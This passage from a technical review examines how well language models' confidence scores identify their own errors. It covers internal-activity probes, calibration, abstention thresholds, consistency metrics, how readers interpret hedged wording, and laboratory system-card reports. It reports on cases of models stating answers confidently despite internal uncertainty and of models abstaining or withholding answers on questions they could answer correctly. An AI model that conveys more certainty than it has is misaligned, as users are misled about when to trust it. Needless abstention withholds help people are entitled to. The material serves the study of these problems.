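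One result suggests that the model did have some information about these errors. When the user offered it the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors but also on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.25, or an AUROC of 0.81. However, an error that persists after one request isn't necessarily as consistent as one that appears in all of 15 random samples.

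### Probes that recognise misconceptions

Experiments with popular misconceptions give clearer evidence that networks can register falsehoods. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA with correct answers and incorrect ones, such as the claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A probe that read the models' internal activity at the end of each answer separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. In the four models where the team compared methods, P(True) and two measures of the spread of the model's output reached only 0.44 to 0.64.

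A very simple rule worked almost as well as the trained probe. It reduces the activity to a few dimensions, then checks whether a new answer is closer to the average for true answers or the average for false ones. The network also seems to make some use of this difference. Qwen2-7B answered 52% of new questions wrongly when the team pushed its activity towards the "true" side as it answered, and 61% when they pushed it the other way.

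The probes' advantage was largely limited to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as the internal measure.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other question sets. On the three ordinary sets, their average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they did worse than chance. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the network's activity did contain the information, but in a different direction. Training probes on several question sets at once raised the AUROC on a set left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91, except in three older GPT-2 models.

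Other papers report similarly mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one form of lying ranked several other kinds of true and false statements in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on the early layers classified simple facts almost perfectly but reversed nearly every label when the statements contained "not". Probes on the middle layers worked on both forms. Poor transfer may therefore reflect the choice of layer or training data, and doesn't prove that the network lacks a general signal of truth.

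The larger problem is that Cho and colleagues supplied the answers themselves. A network may represent a well-known myth as false because its training text contained both the myth and many corrections of it. If the model still repeats the myth, a probe could detect the error. But if the training text contained only the false claim, the network may represent it no differently from a fact.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer a model had written, then trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Every answer in the training data appeared with both words, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that long answers are often wrong. It had to relate the added word to information in the network about the answer.

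They trained the probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets without retraining. For three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. These probes beat ordinary correct-or-incorrect probes in five of the six comparisons. This is modest but real transfer on the models' own answers. However, the test didn't isolate errors the models made consistently. The team kept every distinct answer from 32 samples, so many of the wrong answers were ones the model would rarely give, and a probe could find those by detecting how consistently the model gives an answer.

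### What would show that a model detects its firm errors

A direct test would use only answers that the model gives nearly every time, and compare the wrong ones with correct ones that it repeats just as often. Consistency could not then separate the two groups, so any AUROC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from something else. The questions would have to cover subjects absent from the training data, because a model can learn how often it is right on familiar kinds of questions, as the arithmetic results show.

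The test would also need to compare how well a different model identifies the same errors. If it does equally well, the first model's score may only reflect that some questions are hard or that some answers sound false. The score could still give users a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the first model has any special access to its own errors.

The probes of Tan and colleagues come closest to this test. Their average AUROC of 0.75 on self-consistent errors from a different question set is good evidence that internal activity contains information beyond consistency. But the correct answers in that experiment didn't have to be as consistent as the errors. The spread of meanings had an AUROC as low as 0.36, so the errors were often more consistent than the correct answers. A probe trained on such data could gain a little by rating very consistent answers as less likely to be correct,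 a rule that would fail in normal use.

Comparisons with other models also counted against the idea that a model has special access to its own errors. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activity detected its self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on other models' activity as they read the same answers reached 0.813 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B and 0.874 for Llama 3.1 70B.

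A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because different models seldom make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Combining probes on two models raised the average AUROC for detecting such errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were tested on a different question set from the one they were trained on, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when the set was the same.

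## What a score must preserve to guide decisions

A confidence score is useful only if someone acts on it. A program usually compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to give an answer, withhold it or send the question to a person. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and abstaining counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, answering gains on average

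$$p - (1-p)k$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer ($k = 1$), the program should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% for $k = 4$ and to 90% for $k = 9$.

In the example with 20 answers, a program with $k = 4$ that uses the raw scores would give the 16 answers with stated confidences of 95% and 90%. Ten of these are right and six are wrong, for a total of $10 - 24 = -14$. After rescaling, the three groups score 75%, 50% and 25%. None reaches 80%, so the program always abstains and its total is 0. Rescaling leaves AUROC at 0.70, so the better decisions come entirely from calibration.

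| Cost of an error ($k$) | Threshold | Total with raw scores | Total with 55% for every answer | Total with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | −7 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | −14 | 0 | 0 |

The constant score of 55% prevents the losses, but with it the program can only answer everything or nothing. The rescaled scores do better when the penalty for an error is 1 or 2 points, because they distinguish the eight answers that are right 75% of the time. When the penalty is 4 points, even those eight aren't worth giving.

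A developer could make the same decisions with the raw scores by moving the threshold. For $k = 2$, any threshold between 90% and 95% would select the same eight answers. But finding that threshold requires labelled answers, and a different $k$ may require a different threshold. With calibrated scores, users who know their $k$ can apply the formula.

Sending a question to a person adds a third option. Suppose this costs $h$ points and the person is always right, so it gains $1 - h$. It is better than abstaining if $h$ is below 1, and in that case the program should answer by itself only when

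$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ and $h = 0.8$, the threshold is 60%. Using the rescaled scores, the program gives the eight answers at 75%, which gain 4 points, and sends the other 12 questions to a person, which gains 2.4, for a total of 6.4. Sending all 20 to a person would gain 4. With the raw scores, the program would answer all 20 questions and gain 2.

A program that can search the web must make a similar choice, although a search can also fail. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when to search. It cites several studies in which search agents used their tools more than necessary.

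### Accuracy against coverage

A curve of accuracy against coverage shows the accuracy each threshold would give and the share of questions the model would answer. It is the accuracy-rejection curve described earlier, plotted against the share answered instead of the share discarded. In the example, answering 40% of the questions gives an accuracy of 75%, answering 80% gives 62.5% and answering all of them gives 55%.

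No threshold on these scores gives an accuracy above 75%, and rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the curve. Only better discrimination can raise it. If all 11 correct answers scored higher than the nine wrong ones, the program could answer 55% of the questions without an error.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to show how much imperfect discrimination can reduce coverage. Their simulated model is well calibrated, with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The share of correct answers withheld is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

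The 5% target seems to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. On that reading, the bell curves of signal detection theory also give a loss of 52% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly and leave 590 unanswered, so 12% of its answers would still be wrong. Under the same bell curves, reducing that 12% to 5% would require withholding more than 90% of its correct answers.

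Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because even AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers a model must withhold to reach a particular error rate. The curve also shows whether a model has become better at separating its correct answers from its errors or only answers less often.

GPT-4o made this trade-off in the earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, which raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%. Of every 100 questions, it answered 30.0 correctly and 13.4 incorrectly, compared with 63.7 and 36.3 when it had to answer them all.

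Whether this was an improvement depends on the cost of an error. Abstaining beat answering everything if

$$30.0 - 13.4k > 63.7 - 36.3k$$

which is true when $k$ is above about 1.5. But when $k$ is above about 2.2, the left side is negative, and the model would have done better to answer nothing. GPT-4o's choices were therefore the best of the three policies only within a narrow range of costs.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its rescaled token probability was about 77%. That threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer, but with that penalty the model's choices would have lost about 15 points per 100 questions. One reason is that the model didn't apply the threshold sharply. The fitted curve implies that it would abstain on about 27% of questions at 97% confidence and answer about 27% at 57% confidence.

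The prompt had also warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. With this prompt, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the models in the main analysis. The team left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

### Testing a score before relying on it

A score with a good AUROC on one set of questions can still be unsuitable for making decisions. Five properties matter, and each can be tested.

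| What the score should preserve | Test |
|---|---|
| The order of answers | Measure AUROC and draw the accuracy–coverage curve on answers not used for fitting |
| Enough distinct values to set a threshold | Count the values and find the share of answers at the most common one |
| Stability when the wording changes | Score the same answer under several wordings of the prompt |
| The meaning of the answer | Compare the scores of paraphrases with those of different answers |
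| Validity on new subjects | Fit the score on some subjects and test it on others |

A score with few distinct values leaves few places to set a threshold. The three scores in the example allow coverage of only 0%, 40%, 80% or 100%. A reviewer with time for ten checks would start with the four answers at the lowest score and then have to pick six of the next eight at random. Stated confidence often has this problem, because models tend to repeat the same few round numbers.

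Rewording the prompt can even stop a model from stating a usable confidence score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt. With one version, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score for less than 5% of its answers on three of the five question sets. With most of the other versions, it gave one at least 80% of the time. An average over all versions would have hidden this failure.

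Kumaran and colleagues saw a similar effect on decisions. They instructed models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. This worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%.

A confidence score should change when rewording the prompt changes the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at sorting news stories from 74.7% to 27.6%. A score that stayed the same despite such a drop would be wrong. A fair test of stability therefore compares scores only across prompts that produce answers with the same meaning.

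### Same meaning, same score

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, built this condition into three measures, none of which requires knowing the right answers. For robustness, they gave each model ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They kept the versions that led to the same answer in meaning and calculated the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence scores for each question $i$. Over $N$ questions,

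$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

A robustness of 0.86 means that the scores had an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points across different wordings of the instruction. The questions stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how much the scores vary when a user rephrases a question.

For stability, they used the same formula on answers sampled with a single prompt. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the standard deviation within the largest group. For sensitivity, they compared the largest group with the smallest:

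$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| D_i^{\text{between}} - D_i^{\text{within}} \right|$$

Here $D_i^{\text{between}}$ is the average difference in score between an answer from the largest group and one from the smallest, and $D_i^{\text{within}}$ is the average difference inside the largest group.

Suppose three answers to a question mean "Canberra" and have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, while a fourth means "Sydney" and has a score of 0.4. The standard deviation of the first three scores is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The average difference in score is 0.47 between the groups and 0.04 within the larger one, counting each answer paired with itself. Sensitivity is therefore about 0.42.

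Xia and colleagues tested ten scoring methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They left out agreement across samples because their own measures depend on repeated samples. The figures below are for TriviaQA, averaged over the models.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Probe reading the end of the answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
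| Token probability | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| P(IK), reading only the question | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All the methods were fairly robust and stable, but most had low sensitivity. Stated confidence was one of the worst scores at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but also one of the most robust, because a score that hardly varies is bound to be consistent.

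A weakness of sensitivity and robustness is that they depend on how spread out a method's scores are. In the two rows for token probability, Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.70 but cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05 and raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99. It squeezed the scores closer together, which shrank every difference between them, useful or not. It would be fairer to judge sensitivity relative to the overall spread of a method's scores than to compare raw values.

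Sensitivity also does not depend on direction, because the formula uses absolute differences. A score that was higher for "Sydney" than for "Canberra" would get as much credit as one that was higher for "Canberra" by the same amount. Xia and colleagues partly addressed this by checking cases in which one group of answers was right and the other wrong. Compared with the other cases, sensitivity in these was 0.116 higher for P(True), 0.100 higher for the probe that read the answer, and unchanged for P(IK).

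Their simulation shows why AUROC alone can miss insensitivity. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty, simulated ten answers to each and used the question's chance of a correct answer as the score for all ten. Because this score did not depend on the answers, its sensitivity was zero, yet it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

A score that depends only on the question would still help a user decide which questions to check, since answers to hard questions are more often wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore go too far when they call such a score uninformative in practice. But a score has to depend on the answer to help a program choose between two answers to the same question, or detect an unusual wrong answer to an easy one.

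A score needs a separate test on new subjects because it can identify errors on familiar subjects but track the model's consistency rather than its correctness on unfamiliar ones. AUROC should also be calculated within each subject, as the example with history and medicine questions showed.

### How readers judge a model's wording

Chatbot users usually see a model's wording instead of a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones using that wording. In the main experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

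| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' scores came from token probabilities or P(True), which the readers didn't see. Readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties. If the researchers used it, part of the gap comes from readers giving the same estimate to several answers.

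In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their estimates to the phrase and trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them find errors. The readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

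These phrases appeared regardless of how confident the model was. The researchers then kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's score, to simulate a model that words its answers according to its confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Someone can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Knowing this would have been more useful if participants could have abstained or asked an expert.

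Readers also disagree about what a phrase means. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model seemed in its answer, based on the wording. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit, which were 22 to 29 percentage points apart on average, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to low-confidence phrases, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to high-confidence phrases.

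A phrase that covers a range of 20 percentage points or more can't show whether confidence in an answer is just above or below a threshold of 80%, but it can still separate answers that deserve a check from those that probably don't.

### Rewriting answers to express doubt

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a system that rewrites a model's answers so that their wording matches a calibrated score. To build it, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had language models read statements containing phrases of doubt and rate how confident each statement sounded. They stored each phrase with its average rating and how much its ratings varied.

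For a new answer, the system starts with a confidence score, which can come from the answer's wording, its token probability or agreement across samples. It applies Platt scaling to the score and finds the five phrases whose ratings are closest to the result. Another language model then rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide. An answer with a rescaled confidence of 55% would get wording that the raters placed near 55%.

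Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open models and three question sets. With agreement across 20 samples as the source of confidence, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% when fitted on the same question set and by 30% to 62% when fitted on a different one. They explain that a rule fitted on another set can work better when that set shows a stronger bias in the same direction. In such cases, the fitted rule acts as a general correction for overconfidence.

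They also introduced a measure called faithfulness divergence, which is meant to capture how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. It depends on the average rating $\mu$ and on how closely readers agree. When they agree closely, the formula comes to about

$$\frac{1-\mu}{2\mu} \text{ for a correct answer} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)} \text{ for a wrong one}$$

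Faithfulness divergence rewards wording that expresses too much doubt. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct and readers take the wording to mean 80%, the expected penalty is $0.8 \times 0.125 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5$. If they take it to mean 67%, the expected penalty is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4$. The reported reductions of up to 66% in this measure are therefore weaker evidence than the reductions in ECE.

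The main results don't include AUROC. Platt scaling doesn't improve the order of the scores, so any gain in discrimination would have to come from a better source than the original wording, possibly agreement across samples. The test "readers" were three small language models, which the team had checked against human ratings, so it is still unknown whether people would find more errors in the rewritten answers.

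Yona and colleagues argue for expressing doubt instead of abstaining. If 60% of a model's answers in a group are correct, abstaining on the whole group discards those correct answers, while hedging lets readers decide what to do with each answer. Hedging also helps when errors are more serious for some readers than for others, because a single threshold can't be right for all of them.

Yona and colleagues propose tying the wording to how likely the model is to repeat its answer, not to whether the answer is true. They consider this more achievable because the information is inside the model. But the model would then confidently state any error that it makes every time. They call these cases "honest mistakes" and say that only adding to the model's knowledge can fix them.

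### What laboratories report

Developers' published results mostly describe what a model does at one level of caution. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a document on the model's abilities and risks) that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Lowering the threshold for answering would have the same effect, so these results don't show whether the model's ability to recognise its errors has changed.

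In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Counting these mismatches between the model's wording and its internal uncertainty can't measure how well either one separates right answers from wrong ones.

Independent tests have a similar limitation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. But it ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on that measure, so a low rank could reflect a greater willingness to answer, poorer recognition of errors or both.

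To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to publish a confidence score for every answer, including those the model would normally withhold, and whether each answer was correct. Anyone could then calculate ECE and AUROC and plot accuracy at every level of coverage.
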